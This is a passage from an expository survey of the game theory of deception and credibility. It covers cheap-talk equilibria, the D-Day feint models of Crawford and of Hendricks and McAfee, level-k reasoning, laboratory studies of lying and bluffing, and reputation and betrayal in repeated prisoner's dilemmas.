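| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0.0833 |

Even a bias of 1% of the range limits the engineer to seven possible reports, the highest of which covers more than a quarter of the range. Once the bias reaches 25%, he can convey nothing, although he and the mayor still agree that a bridge with a higher θ deserves more money.

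The engineer may be able to say more if there are two bridges. Sobel's survey describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that a sender can sometimes credibly rank several things even when he can't say anything credible about each one alone. Suppose the right amounts for the two bridges are independent, and the engineer says only which bridge needs more. The mayor then spends 2/3 on that one and 1/3 on the other, the averages of the larger and smaller amounts. The engineer would like more for both, but he has no reason to lie about the order, because he too wants the larger sum to go to the bridge that needs it more. This works however large b is, provided it is the same for both bridges. The mayor's average loss per bridge falls from 1/12 to 1/18.

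A second adviser can also help. If two engineers both know θ, the mayor can compare their reports and, when they differ, choose an amount that gives neither a reason to lie. According to Sobel, she can learn θ exactly this way if the engineers' biases are small enough.

### Honest vagueness or discounted exaggeration

The model determines how much the mayor learns, but not which words the engineer uses. He might say "between 2/15 and 7/15", which is true but leaves out the exact figure. He could also say "0.9" for every figure in that range, as long as she knew what he meant. Sobel shows that any equilibrium in which the receiver learns something can use either honest or dishonest messages, with the same actions and payoffs.

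Kartik and Sobel (2010), in an earlier paper with the same title as Gordon and colleagues' paper, argue that the engineer will exaggerate. They assume that words have an order of strength and that both players respect it. The engineer never uses a weaker word for a higher figure, and the mayor never spends less after hearing a stronger one. Suppose there are five words, "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge", and each literally refers to a fifth of the range. The engineer needs only three of them when b is 1/20.

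If the engineer never said "huge", the mayor would take it to mean the highest figure, 1, and would spend the full million. An engineer with a figure close to 1 would want that, so he would start to say it. If he never says "tiny", she takes it to mean 0 and would spend nothing. But an engineer whose figure is 0 wants 0.05, and the lowest report he uses gets him 0.067, which is closer to what he wants than 0 is. So "tiny" and "small" stay out of use.

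Gordon and colleagues make this rigorous by repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They show that, under a technical condition this example satisfies, only the equilibrium with the most intervals remains, and the sender uses only the strongest words.

| True figure | Engineer says | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "medium" | 0.4 to 0.6 |
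| 0.13 to 0.47 | "large" | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "huge" | 0.8 to 1 |

Four out of five reports are now false, but the mayor knows exactly what to infer from each one, like an employer who correctly discounts inflated recommendation letters.

Gordon and colleagues also show that players can reach this equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting to each other. Suppose there are only three words, "small", "medium" and "large", and the mayor at first takes each to mean a third of the range. The engineer does best to say "medium" for figures above 0.28 and "large" for figures above 0.62. Once she learns to discount this, he lowers the boundaries to 0.25 and 0.58. The changes shrink, and the boundaries approach 2/15 and 7/15. Further exaggeration would make her spend more than he wants.

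Exaggeration doesn't always stabilize. In an experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two competing senders exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. The experiment isn't a direct test of the model, because each sender's private information was about his own preferences.

The argument for exaggeration depends on how listeners would interpret a word that nobody uses. If an unused "huge" could mean anything, the engineer would have no particular reason to say it, and honest vagueness or even babbling could survive. The assumption that words keep their order seems reasonable for grades and praise, where everyone agrees which terms are stronger, but it would be harder to defend for words with no natural order.

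### Who loses from the ability to lie

In this model, the engineer doesn't benefit on average from being able to shade the truth. The table compares the average losses for b = 1/20 with what they would be if he had to reveal θ.

| Outcome | Mayor's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.0025 |

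The engineer's average loss is always b², or 0.0025, more than the mayor's. In every equilibrium, she spends the right amount on average, so his messages never get him the extra 50,000 on average. Their vagueness only makes her spending less accurate, which hurts them both. He would therefore commit to telling the truth if he could do so before learning θ. Once he knows θ, he may be better off without that commitment. If θ is 0.25, for example, he wants her to spend 0.30, and she spends exactly that in the equilibrium with three intervals.

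Sobel notes that the same holds for the wider class of models that satisfy one of Crawford and Sobel's conditions. The receiver always prefers to hear the whole truth, and the sender would also earn more on average if the receiver were fully informed. A promise to be honest doesn't solve the problem, because it is cheap talk too. The engineer needs some way to prove what he knows, or a penalty that makes lying unattractive.

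### Lies that should not work

In all of these equilibria, the receiver correctly understands how the sender uses words. Opponents ignore each other's messages, and a mayor discounts her engineer's exaggerations by the right amount. Crawford objects that deception is common and often succeeds, even in zero-sum games. By this theory, Cao Cao should have ignored the campfires beside the bad road, and Kongming would have gained nothing by lighting them.

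Kartik and Sobel's argument explains why an engineer exaggerates upwards rather than downwards, but not why anyone would be deceived. Crawford adds that real senders tend to be more truthful, and real receivers more trusting, than any equilibrium predicts. To explain successful lies between enemies, we have to drop the assumption that every listener knows exactly how far to trust the speaker.

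## Deceiving opponents who are not fully rational: feints, false statements and laboratory evidence

In the spring of 1944, the Germans expected the Allies to invade France but did not know where. The obvious place was the Pas de Calais, opposite Dover, but the Allies had chosen Normandy. To keep German troops at Calais, the Allies invented an army and put a real general, George Patton, in command. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) lists the army's plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks, rubber landing craft and coded radio traffic. It also mentions dummy paratroopers that smoked and played recorded gunfire. The Allies fed false information to known enemy agents and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The plan, Operation Fortitude, also had a northern half that threatened Norway, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies*. The German high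 command took the Normandy landings for a diversion, and 19 divisions stayed at Calais after D-Day.

Crawford finds two things puzzling about this success. Why did the Germans pay attention to a signal from an enemy, when inflatable tanks made it easy to fake? And if the Allies expected to be believed, why didn't they feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the better prize?

### The D-Day game

Crawford's 2003 model reduces the invasion to a zero-sum game. The table gives the Allies' payoff, where a is greater than 1 because Calais is closer to England.

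| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | a |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the Allies attack Calais. The Germans lose 1 − p on average if they defend Calais and ap if they defend Normandy. These losses are equal when p = 1/(1 + a). The same calculation for the Allies shows that the Germans must defend Calais with probability a/(1 + a), which is also the value of the game to the Allies.

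So the more attractive Calais is, the less often the Allies should attack it. Similarly, Hider in Pick-a-Hand could only rarely risk the bigger prize. After rescaling, the payoffs in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* (Crawford, 2004) give a = 3/2. The Allies then attack Calais two times in five, the Germans defend it three times in five, and the Allies' average payoff is 0.6.

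In this equilibrium, the probability of the historical outcome, in which the Allies attack Normandy while the Germans guard Calais, is 9/25. Crawford finds this explanation unhelpful because neither side seems to have chosen at random. Fortitude would also have no effect in this equilibrium, since opponents in a zero-sum game ignore each other's cheap talk.

### Feints that cost something

Hendricks and McAfee keep both sides fully rational but drop the assumption that an attacker can signal without weakening his real attack, since forces used for a feint are not available for that attack. In their model, the attacker sends a share x of his forces to his real target and the rest to the other site. The defender can't see x, but she receives a signal pointing to one of the two sites. The signal points to the real target with probability p(x). It is always right if the attacker sends all his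 forces to the real target, and right half the time if he divides them equally.

The defender then divides her own forces. Let y₁ be the share she sends to the real target if the signal is right, and y₂ the share she sends there if it is wrong. When the attacker cares only about one site, his payoff is

x − [p(x)y₁ + (1 − p(x))y₂],

his own strength at the target minus the average strength of the defence. If the defender ignored the signal, y₁ and y₂ would be equal, and a feint would waste troops. The attacker would then send everything to his target, the signal would always be right, and the defender would be foolish to ignore it. So in equilibrium she has to give it some weight, and that gives him a reason to feint.

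The size of the feint depends on how well the defender can observe the attacker's forces. Suppose she can recognise an undivided force but has trouble telling a 70–30 split from a 30–70 one. Moving a few units away from the target then makes her signal much less reliable, so the attacker always makes a small feint and keeps most of his forces for the real attack. If she can nearly always tell which site has the larger force, a small feint changes nothing, and he has to put more than half of his forces into the feint to mislead her. But if he always did that, she would defend the site with the smaller force, so he randomises between sending everything to the real target and making a large feint.

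Suppose, for example, that the two sites are equally likely to be the real target, and that the best large feint uses 60% of the attacker's forces and produces a wrong signal 90% of the time. Let y₁ be the share of the defender's forces at the site the signal points to, and y₂ the share at the other. The attacker earns 1 − y₁ without a feint and 0.4 − 0.1y₁ − 0.9y₂ with one. These are equal when y₁ − y₂ = 2/3, so the defender must send 5/6 of her forces wherever the signal points. If she divides her forces in proportion to the probabilities of the two targets, the signal must be right five times in six. Since it is wrong only in 90% of feints, he must feint in 5/27 of his attacks, or about 19%. As with bluffs in poker, the feints work because most of the forces she observes are real.

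Hendricks and McAfee also find that when the defender already observes the attacker well, improving her observation further helps the attacker, because he can then mislead her with a smaller diversion.

Hendricks and McAfee's model explains why a rational commander might react to troops massing at Calais, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why he would react to decoys such as rubber boats. Crawford describes the fake army as approximately cheap talk, and his 2003 paper set out to explain costless lies that the other side observes clearly. The bombing of Calais was costly, which supports Hendricks and McAfee. But their model treats the two sites symmetrically, so it can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais, the better site.

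### Levels of reasoning

Crawford instead gives up the assumption that all players predict each other correctly. In a new situation, players have no experience to correct their predictions, and few people work out an equilibrium in their heads. Experiments by the economist Rosemarie Nagel suggest that many people reason only a few steps ahead. In each experiment, 15 to 18 people chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to a fixed fraction of the average won a prize. If the fraction is one half, nobody should choose more than 50, so nobody should choose more than 25, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. None of Nagel's subjects chose 0. Many of their guesses clustered around 25, 12.5 and 6.25, as if they had taken one, two or three steps from a naive guess of 50.

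In a level-k model, a level-0 player is naive, a level-1 player chooses a best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses a best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. For the D-Day game without messages, Crawford assumes that a level-0 player picks a site at random. A level-1 attacker then chooses Calais because the prize there is bigger, and a level-1 defender guards Calais because losing it would be worse.

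| Level | Allies attack | Germans defend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calais | Calais |
| 2 | Normandy | Calais |
| 3 | Normandy | Normandy |
| 4 | Calais | Normandy |

The model predicts the historical outcome if the Allies were at level 2 or 3 and the Germans at level 1 or 2. But it predicts this without any fake army, and other combinations of levels predict each of the other outcomes, so a single battle is almost no test of the theory.

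Experiments with many players are more informative. Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller asked some people to hide a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and others to look for it. In equilibrium, both sides choose each box a quarter of the time. In the experiment, 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, apparently because it seemed the least conspicuous. As a result, the seekers found the prize more than a quarter of the time, which the hiders could have prevented by choosing at random.

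Crawford assumes a different kind of naivety when players can send messages. He thinks that people who hear a statement, even from an enemy, first work out its literal meaning. So a level-0 attacker announces his real target, and a level-0 defender believes him. A level-1 attacker expects her to believe him, so he lies. A level-2 defender expects a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. A level-3 attacker expects this and tells the truth.

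*Three Kingdoms* describes what both generals were thinking in the campfire story, and Crawford classifies Kongming as level 3 and Cao Cao as level 2. These levels explain why Kongming's message was true, but not why he chose the harder road. A level-3 Kongming, sure that Cao Cao would do the opposite of what the fires suggested, should have lit them beside the easy road and waited there, since both generals preferred that road.

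### Sophisticated players among naive ones

*Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford's 2003 paper, adds sophisticated players, who know how many players of each kind there are and respond correctly. Naive attackers are either liars or truth-tellers, and naive defenders are either believers or inverters, who expect the opposite of what they hear. Every naive attacker expects his message to fool the defender, so he attacks Calais, the bigger prize.

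In another example with a = 3/2, half of all attackers are liars, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated. Half of all defenders are believers, 20% are inverters and 30% are sophisticated. A sophisticated defender who hears "Normandy" knows that she faces a liar and guards Calais. If she hears "Calais", she faces a truth-teller with probability 0.6 and a sophisticated attacker, who may be bound for Normandy, with probability 0.4. If he is, she loses 0.4 on average by guarding Calais and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 by guarding Normandy, so she guards Calais whichever message she hears.

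The next table shows what a sophisticated attacker earns against each kind of defender.

| He announces | He attacks | Believer | Inverter | Sophisticated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Normandy | Calais | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Normandy | Normandy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Calais | Calais | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

The attacker's best plan is the one the Allies followed, which was to feint at Calais and land at Normandy. Feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais would win more against defenders who believe the feint, but sophisticated defenders guard Calais whatever the attacker announces. The Allies' choice of the lesser prize therefore makes sense if they thought they might be facing a sophisticated opponent.

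The sophisticated defender loses to him every time they meet, but she isn't making a mistake. She knows that two out of five announcements of "Calais" are feints, and she guards Calais because the other three are true. Her average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.45 for inverters, 0.95 for believers and 0.60 in the standard equilibrium. According to the paper's abstract, rational players in such equilibria exploit naive ones without being fooled themselves.

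Crawford argues that sophisticated attackers never try for the bigger prize in any sensible equilibrium. In this example, however, that depends on the numbers. The feint at Calais is better only if

(share of sophisticated defenders) > (a − 1) × (share of believers).

Here 0.30 is more than 0.25. But if a were 2, pretending to attack Normandy and then taking Calais would earn 1.00, and the feint at Calais only 0.80. With a prize that large, the attacker does better by targeting the believers.

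The result changes when most players are sophisticated. Suppose 90% of the players on each side are sophisticated and the rest are evenly divided between the two naive kinds. If sophisticated attackers kept announcing Calais and landing in Normandy, sophisticated defenders would learn to guard Normandy after that announcement. In equilibrium, sophisticated attackers make each announcement half the time and attack Calais a third of the time. Since naive attackers always attack Calais, 40% of all attacks are on Calais after either announcement. Sophisticated defenders guard Calais 61% of the time, and defenders as a whole guard it 60% of the time.

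These frequencies are the same as in the game without messages. A believer now loses 0.60 on average, the same as everyone else, because announcements no longer carry any information about the target. The sophisticated players unintentionally protect her by making it unprofitable to lie to her.

### Planting a false belief

Crawford's naive players misjudge how their opponents think. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, study people whose information about others is correct but too coarse. Suppose that manipulative people avoid looking others in the eye unless they stand to gain by it, while everyone else always does so. Half of all people are manipulative, and only a quarter of meetings offer anything to gain. On average, a manipulative person therefore makes eye contact a quarter of the time. Someone who knows only this average and is looked in the eye concludes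 that the other person is honest with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8.

But in meetings where there is something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the true probability is still one half. Ettinger and Jehiel link this to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and underestimate the effect of the situation.

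A two-round example shows how an early move can exploit the same error. Half of all informants are honest. The others are enemies, who tell the truth about something minor in the first round and lie about something important in the second. A listener knows only that enemies lie half the time. When the first report turns out to be true, she raises the probability that the informant is honest from 1/2 to 2/3. She then estimates the chance of a lie in the second round as 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, but it is actually 1/2. If there are ten reports and enemies lie only in the last, nine true reports lead her to estimate the chance of a lie at about 3%, although it is still 50%.

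A rational listener would learn nothing from the early reports, because enemies and honest informants both tell the truth then. An opponent can profit by building a reputation with a coarse reasoner even in a zero-sum game, where the coarse reasoner could always secure the value of the game by playing her equilibrium strategy. In the published version, *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel apply the approach to bargaining and find a deceptive tactic that is hard to explain if everyone is fully rational.

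Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) tested the idea in a laboratory in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*. Senders made a series of reports, and the report in one key period mattered more than the others. Some senders were benevolent. About 25% of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, and this tactic earned more on average than any other that players used. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution at the key period. Standard equilibrium theory does not predict this pattern. Ettinger and Jehiel can account for it by assuming that three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely, though they chose that proportion to fit the data.

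Jehiel (2026) argues in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that people may not notice such a mistake in complex settings, because they face too many different situations to collect enough evidence about each one and so rely on averages. This is plausible for an investor or a voter, but less so for a regular poker player, who sees the same few situations every evening.

### False statements in the laboratory

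During the technology boom around 2000, Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, never gave an internet stock either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale. He kept a favourable public rating on one company while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but disparaged it in private emails. The authorities later barred him from the industry for life and fined him millions of dollars.

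Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) based an experiment on his case, which Crawford describes. A sender learns a number S from 1 to 5 and sends a message from 1 to 5. The receiver then chooses an action from 1 to 5. She wants the action to equal S, while the sender wants it to equal S + b, where b is 0, 1 or 2. The game is a small version of the engineer and the mayor, and the theory makes clear predictions.

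- If b is 0, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes him.
- If b is 1, the sender can credibly reveal only whether S is 1. For any higher number, his messages tell the receiver nothing more, and she chooses 3 or 4.
- If b is 2, his messages are uninformative, and she always chooses 3.

When the two sides' interests matched (b = 0), people behaved as predicted. When their interests differed, senders exaggerated, but their messages still tracked the true number more closely than the theory allows. Receivers also trusted the messages too much, choosing higher actions than were good for them given how the senders actually behaved.

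Level-k reasoning explains both mistakes. Suppose a level-0 receiver takes each message literally. A level-1 sender then adds b to the truth, and a level-1 receiver subtracts b from the message. A level-2 sender therefore adds 2b. With b = 1 and a highest possible message of 5, the senders send the following messages.

| True number | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
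| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Almost every message is false, but they remain informative because each sender starts from the truth and moves only a few steps away from it. A receiver who subtracts too little from the message chooses too high an action. Crawford reports that the players' choices closely matched levels 1 to 3.

The level-k model leaves out aversion to lying, which could also make senders more truthful. But this aversion would not explain why receivers are too trusting. If receivers knew that senders were reluctant to lie, their trust would be justified.

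Receivers' actions followed the true number less closely as b increased, which is the main lesson of Crawford and Sobel's model. The equilibrium theory therefore correctly predicted how a conflict of interest affects communication, although it was wrong about how much people say and believe.

People can also be deceived because they are too suspicious. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson consider a man and a woman dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and doesn't want oranges. If both are honest, a fair division gives her two apples and him everything else, so each gets fruit they value at $20. Instead, she claims to like all the fruit equally and offers him the three oranges for the three apples. He gets $15 and thinks they have split a $30 basket evenly, while she gets $30.

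Under certain conditions, a negotiator's best lie is to claim the same preferences as the opponent. The lie works because negotiators tend to assume that the other side wants exactly what they want, even when it doesn't. In a simulation with five issues and all 14,400 combinations of preferences, this lie never did worse than honesty, but the simulation assumed that the liar knew the other side's preferences and that the other side told the truth. Gratch and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with the same deal when a lying computer agent offered it than when an honest one did.

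### Betting against someone who knows more

A player can also be misled when nobody has said anything, if she doesn't ask why her opponent is willing to bet. Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang (2014) tested this with a game that Crawford reproduces. The game has three equally likely states, A, B and C. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and Player 2 learns only whether it is A. If both bet, they receive the amounts in the table. If either passes, each gets 10.

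| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

When Player 1 knows that the state is A or B, a bet seems to be worth an average of 15 to him. But Player 2 would get nothing in state A and will know it, so she will pass. A bet can therefore go ahead only in state B, where Player 1 gets 5, so he should pass too. When Player 2 knows that the state is B or C, a bet seems to be worth an average of 17.5 to her, but Player 1 will accept only in C, where she gets 5. So in the sensible equilibrium no bet goes ahead.

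Half of the subjects in the experiment bet. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent's decision does not depend on what the opponent knows. If everyone had reasoned this way, all of the Player 1s and two thirds of the Player 2s would have bet, many more than actually did. Brocas and colleagues found separate groups of subjects who behaved like levels 1, 2 and 3, and another group whose choices fitted no level. Crawford compares the level-1 players to a gambler in a Damon Runyon story, whose father warns him that if a stranger bets that the jack of spades will jump out of a new pack and squirt cider in his ear, he will get an ear full of cider.

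### Do people bluff at the right rate?

Poker allows an exact test because the theory specifies how often players should bluff and call. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (Rapoport et al., 1997), thirty pairs of people played three two-player games. The equilibrium did not predict the behaviour of individuals or of the group as a whole. Players with private information bluffed too rarely, and their opponents called too often. Bluffing less made sense against opponents who called so often, but those opponents should have called less against people who rarely bluffed. A simple learning model matched the general changes in bluffing and calling over time.

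Van Essen and Wooders (2013) tested whether experience helps in *Blind Stealing*. They recruited 34 students who played poker online and had played the game for more than four years on average, and 42 students who did not play. Each pair played up to 200 hands with a deck of one ace and three kings. In each hand, one player antes 1 chip, the other antes 2, and each gets one card. The first player may fold or bet 3 more chips. If the first player bets, the second may fold or call for 2 more. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it.

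In equilibrium, both players always play an ace. The first player bets with half of his kings, and the second calls with three quarters of hers. Suppose she holds a king and he bets. He has an ace in a quarter of all deals and always bets with it. Both have kings in half of all deals, and he bets in half of those, so the two cases are equally likely. A call loses her 2 chips in the first case and wins her 2 in the second, which makes her indifferent between calling and folding. He earns an average of 1/8 chip per hand from his position. If she could see his card, he would lose an average of 1/4 chip, so the chance to bluff is worth 3/8 chip per hand.

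To keep attitudes to risk out of the results, Van Essen and Wooders paid players in chances of winning a single $50 prize. A player who finished with 120 of the 200 chips had a 60% chance of winning it.

Both groups bet too often, but the poker players were closer to the equilibrium rate. The other students also called too often, while the poker players called at about the equilibrium rate. In both groups, players differed from one another more than the theory allows. By the second half of the experiment, the other students had improved so much that Van Essen and Wooders could no longer reject the hypothesis that the two groups bet and called at the same rates. The poker players who bet most aggressively in their recorded online games also did so in the laboratory.

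People bluffed too little in Rapoport's experiment but bet too much in Van Essen and Wooders's. The games were different, and Rapoport's instructions were mostly abstract, while Van Essen and Wooders used the language of real poker. So the evidence doesn't show that people are generally too timid or too bold. The only error common to both experiments was that inexperienced players called too often.

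Evidence from other games is mixed too. Studies of tennis serves and football penalties found that professionals mix their choices roughly as the theory predicts. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported that Spanish footballers also did so in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not replicate this with American soccer players or professional poker players, and none of the soccer players spontaneously said the experiment reminded them of penalty kicks. Wooders re-examined the Spanish data and found that the players' frequencies were too close to the predicted ones, since random choices should vary more from player to player. Van Essen and Wooders used realistic rules and language partly because experts may not recognise a familiar problem in abstract form.

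A player who knows that opponents make such mistakes can do better than the equilibrium strategy. Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, find that the best strategies become more exploitative when one player is less sophisticated. In the game with one ace and three kings, suppose the second player calls every bet. The equilibrium strategy still earns the first player 1/8 chip per hand, but he earns 1/4 if he stops bluffing and bets only with the ace.

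## Promises and betrayal when agreements cannot be enforced

A promise that nobody can enforce is cheap talk, and a rational listener should believe it only if the speaker will still want to keep it when the time comes. Often he will, because he would lose his future dealings with the listener if he broke it. Betrayal, which means breaking an agreement that another player was relying on, is therefore largely a decision about timing. A player weighs what he can gain by betraying today against what the agreement would still bring him if he waited.

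### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose Alice and Bob each promise to deliver goods to the other, and each then decides in secret whether to keep the promise. The table gives Alice's payoff first. The payoffs make this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

| | Bob keeps his promise | Bob breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
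| Alice breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that they will trade again, and that after the first betrayal neither of them ever keeps a promise again. Let T be the temptation to betray (5), R the reward when both keep their promises (3) and P the payoff when both break them (1). If Bob always keeps his word, he expects R + δR + δ²R + …, which is R/(1 − δ). If he breaks it now, he gets T once and P in every later round. So keeping his promise pays if

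R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 2/4, or one half. If δ is 0.8, Bob expects 15 points from keeping his promises and 9 from betraying Alice at once. If δ is 0.4, he expects 5 from keeping them and 5.67 from betrayal.

Alice's threat to stop cooperating is credible because once each person expects the other to break promises, the best reply is to break them too. For the same reason, two people who never trust each other are also in equilibrium, however long they expect to go on trading, so the condition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

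A milder punishment requires a higher δ. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat, copying Bob's move from the previous round. Bob can break one promise, accept 0 in the next round while she retaliates, and return to cooperation. This earns him 5 over the two rounds, compared with 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both, so he keeps his promises only if δ is at least 2/3.

Every round of this game is the same, so a player who has no reason to betray today will have none tomorrow, but in real life the opportunities vary. At δ = 0.8, Bob's future trade with Alice is worth 8 points more to him than future mutual betrayal, while an ordinary betrayal gains him only 2. He should betray her if he ever gets a chance to gain more than 8 by doing so, or if he learns that the relationship is about to end.

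### When both players know which round is the last

Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will trade exactly ten times. In the tenth round, they have no later trades to put at risk, so both break their promises. In the ninth, both know that they will break their promises in the tenth whatever happens now, so they have nothing to lose by breaking them a round earlier. The same argument applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Each earns 10 points in total, instead of the 30 they would have earned by keeping their promises.

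*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) starts from many experiments in which both players often cooperated for at least part of the game and earned more than the theory allows.

One explanation is that the argument depends on a great deal of shared knowledge. Alice must know which round is the last, know that Bob knows it, know that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

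### A small doubt about character

Kreps and colleagues keep the known last round but assume Alice thinks there is a small probability q that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise, he is selfish and rational.

Alice can safely cooperate until he first breaks a promise and then never trust him again. Compared with mutual betrayal, she gains 2 points a round if he plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point in total if he doesn't. With 100 rounds left and q = 0.1, her expected gain is at least 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 19 points.

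A selfish Bob can profit from her doubt. The first time he breaks a promise that a tit-for-tat player would have kept, he proves that he is selfish. The unravelling argument then applies, and both players betray each other in every remaining round. An early betrayal gains him 2 points but ends the cooperation, so he imitates a tit-for-tat player until few rounds are left.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any betrayal has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we leave out equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for one player without hurting the other, nobody breaks a promise while more than

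1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain. Here a is the payoff from betraying someone and b the payoff from being betrayed, on a scale where mutual betrayal earns 0 and mutual cooperation earns 1. Alice and Bob's payoffs give a = 2 and b = −1/2, so the limit is 6/q + 3. If q is 1%, betrayal can occur only in the last 603 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the players cooperate at least 94% of the time.

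The limit is loose. For a = 1.5 and b = −1, the formula allows betrayal in the last ten rounds even when Alice is certain that Bob plays tit-for-tat, though she would then have reason to betray him only in the last round.

This can work even if nobody is fooled. In another version, Bob is selfish and Alice knows it, but Bob is not sure that she knows. He keeps his promises in the hope that she will take him for a tit-for-tat player, and she pretends to be fooled because she benefits too. Kreps and colleagues also describe a case in which Bob knows that she knows, but she is unsure of that. He still imitates a tit-for-tat player, although he knows he can't deceive her, and she still pretends to be fooled. Cooperation lasts until near the end of the game as long as Bob's selfishness is not common knowledge.

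The result depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose instead that Alice suspects only that Bob might prefer mutual cooperation to betrayal. If nobody doubts Alice's own preferences, the promises fail from the first round as before. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to do so, and they may equally well never start cooperating. Imitating a tit-for-tat player is more useful because such a player starts by cooperating, whatever he expects the other to do.

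In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

### How long to keep up an act

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) applies the same idea to other reputations, such as one for toughness. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts that analysis to politics in an example small enough to follow round by round.

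A board must fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, for each of five terms. One candidate is dull but safe and is worth half a point to the board per term. The other is able, and is worth 1 point per term if he follows the policy the board likes and nothing if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is one chance in three that he shares its views. If he doesn't, he is a radical, who gains 2 points from each term in office and 1 point from each term in which he follows his own policy, in office or out.

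If there were only one term, the board would choose the safe candidate. With five, it appoints the able one, and a radical follows the board's policy for three terms. The board learns nothing from this, because a loyal candidate would have done the same. In the fourth term, a radical follows the board's policy only half the time. If the board sees its own policy again, the probability that he is loyal rises to

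(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The board is then indifferent between the two candidates for the last term and appoints the able one half the time. If he is a radical, he follows his own policy in that term. If he already followed it in the fourth term, the board appoints the safe candidate.

A radical is willing to randomise between revealing himself and pretending in the fourth term because both choices earn him an average of 4 points over the last two terms. If he reveals himself, he earns 3 points and then 1 out of office. If he pretends once more, he earns 2 points and then has an even chance of earning 3 or 1. He averages a total of 10 points over the five terms, twice what he would earn if the board knew his views.

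Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board also does better when it doesn't know the man is a radical. If it knows, it appoints the safe candidate every time and earns 2.5 points. If it doesn't know, it averages 3.875 points from the same radical, because he behaves well for three terms or more. A false reputation can therefore benefit the people it misleads, provided keeping it up requires good behaviour for long enough and the eventual betrayal is no worse than any other.

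### An enemy who tells the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives she doesn't know. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information, and Sobel describes when that person benefits from exploiting this credibility to betray her. Salonen and Wiberg summarise his idea by saying that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend.

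We can see the trade-off in a simplified version with two rounds. In each round, a receiver chooses between two options. She wins the round's stake if she chooses correctly and loses it if she doesn't. She has no idea which option is right, but her adviser knows and tells her that one of them is. The adviser is either a friend, who wants her to win and always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. She thinks he is more likely to be a friend, and after each round she finds out whether his advice was true.

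An enemy who lies in the first round gains the first stake, because she follows his advice. She then knows what he is and ignores him, so in the second round she guesses and he breaks even on average. An enemy who waits has to help her win the first stake, which costs him the same amount, but he then gains the second. If the stakes are s₁ and s₂, waiting pays when

s₂ − s₁ > s₁,

that is, when the second stake is more than twice the first. The table shows an enemy's earnings when the stakes are 10 and 100.

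| Enemy's plan | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | +10 | 0 | +10 |
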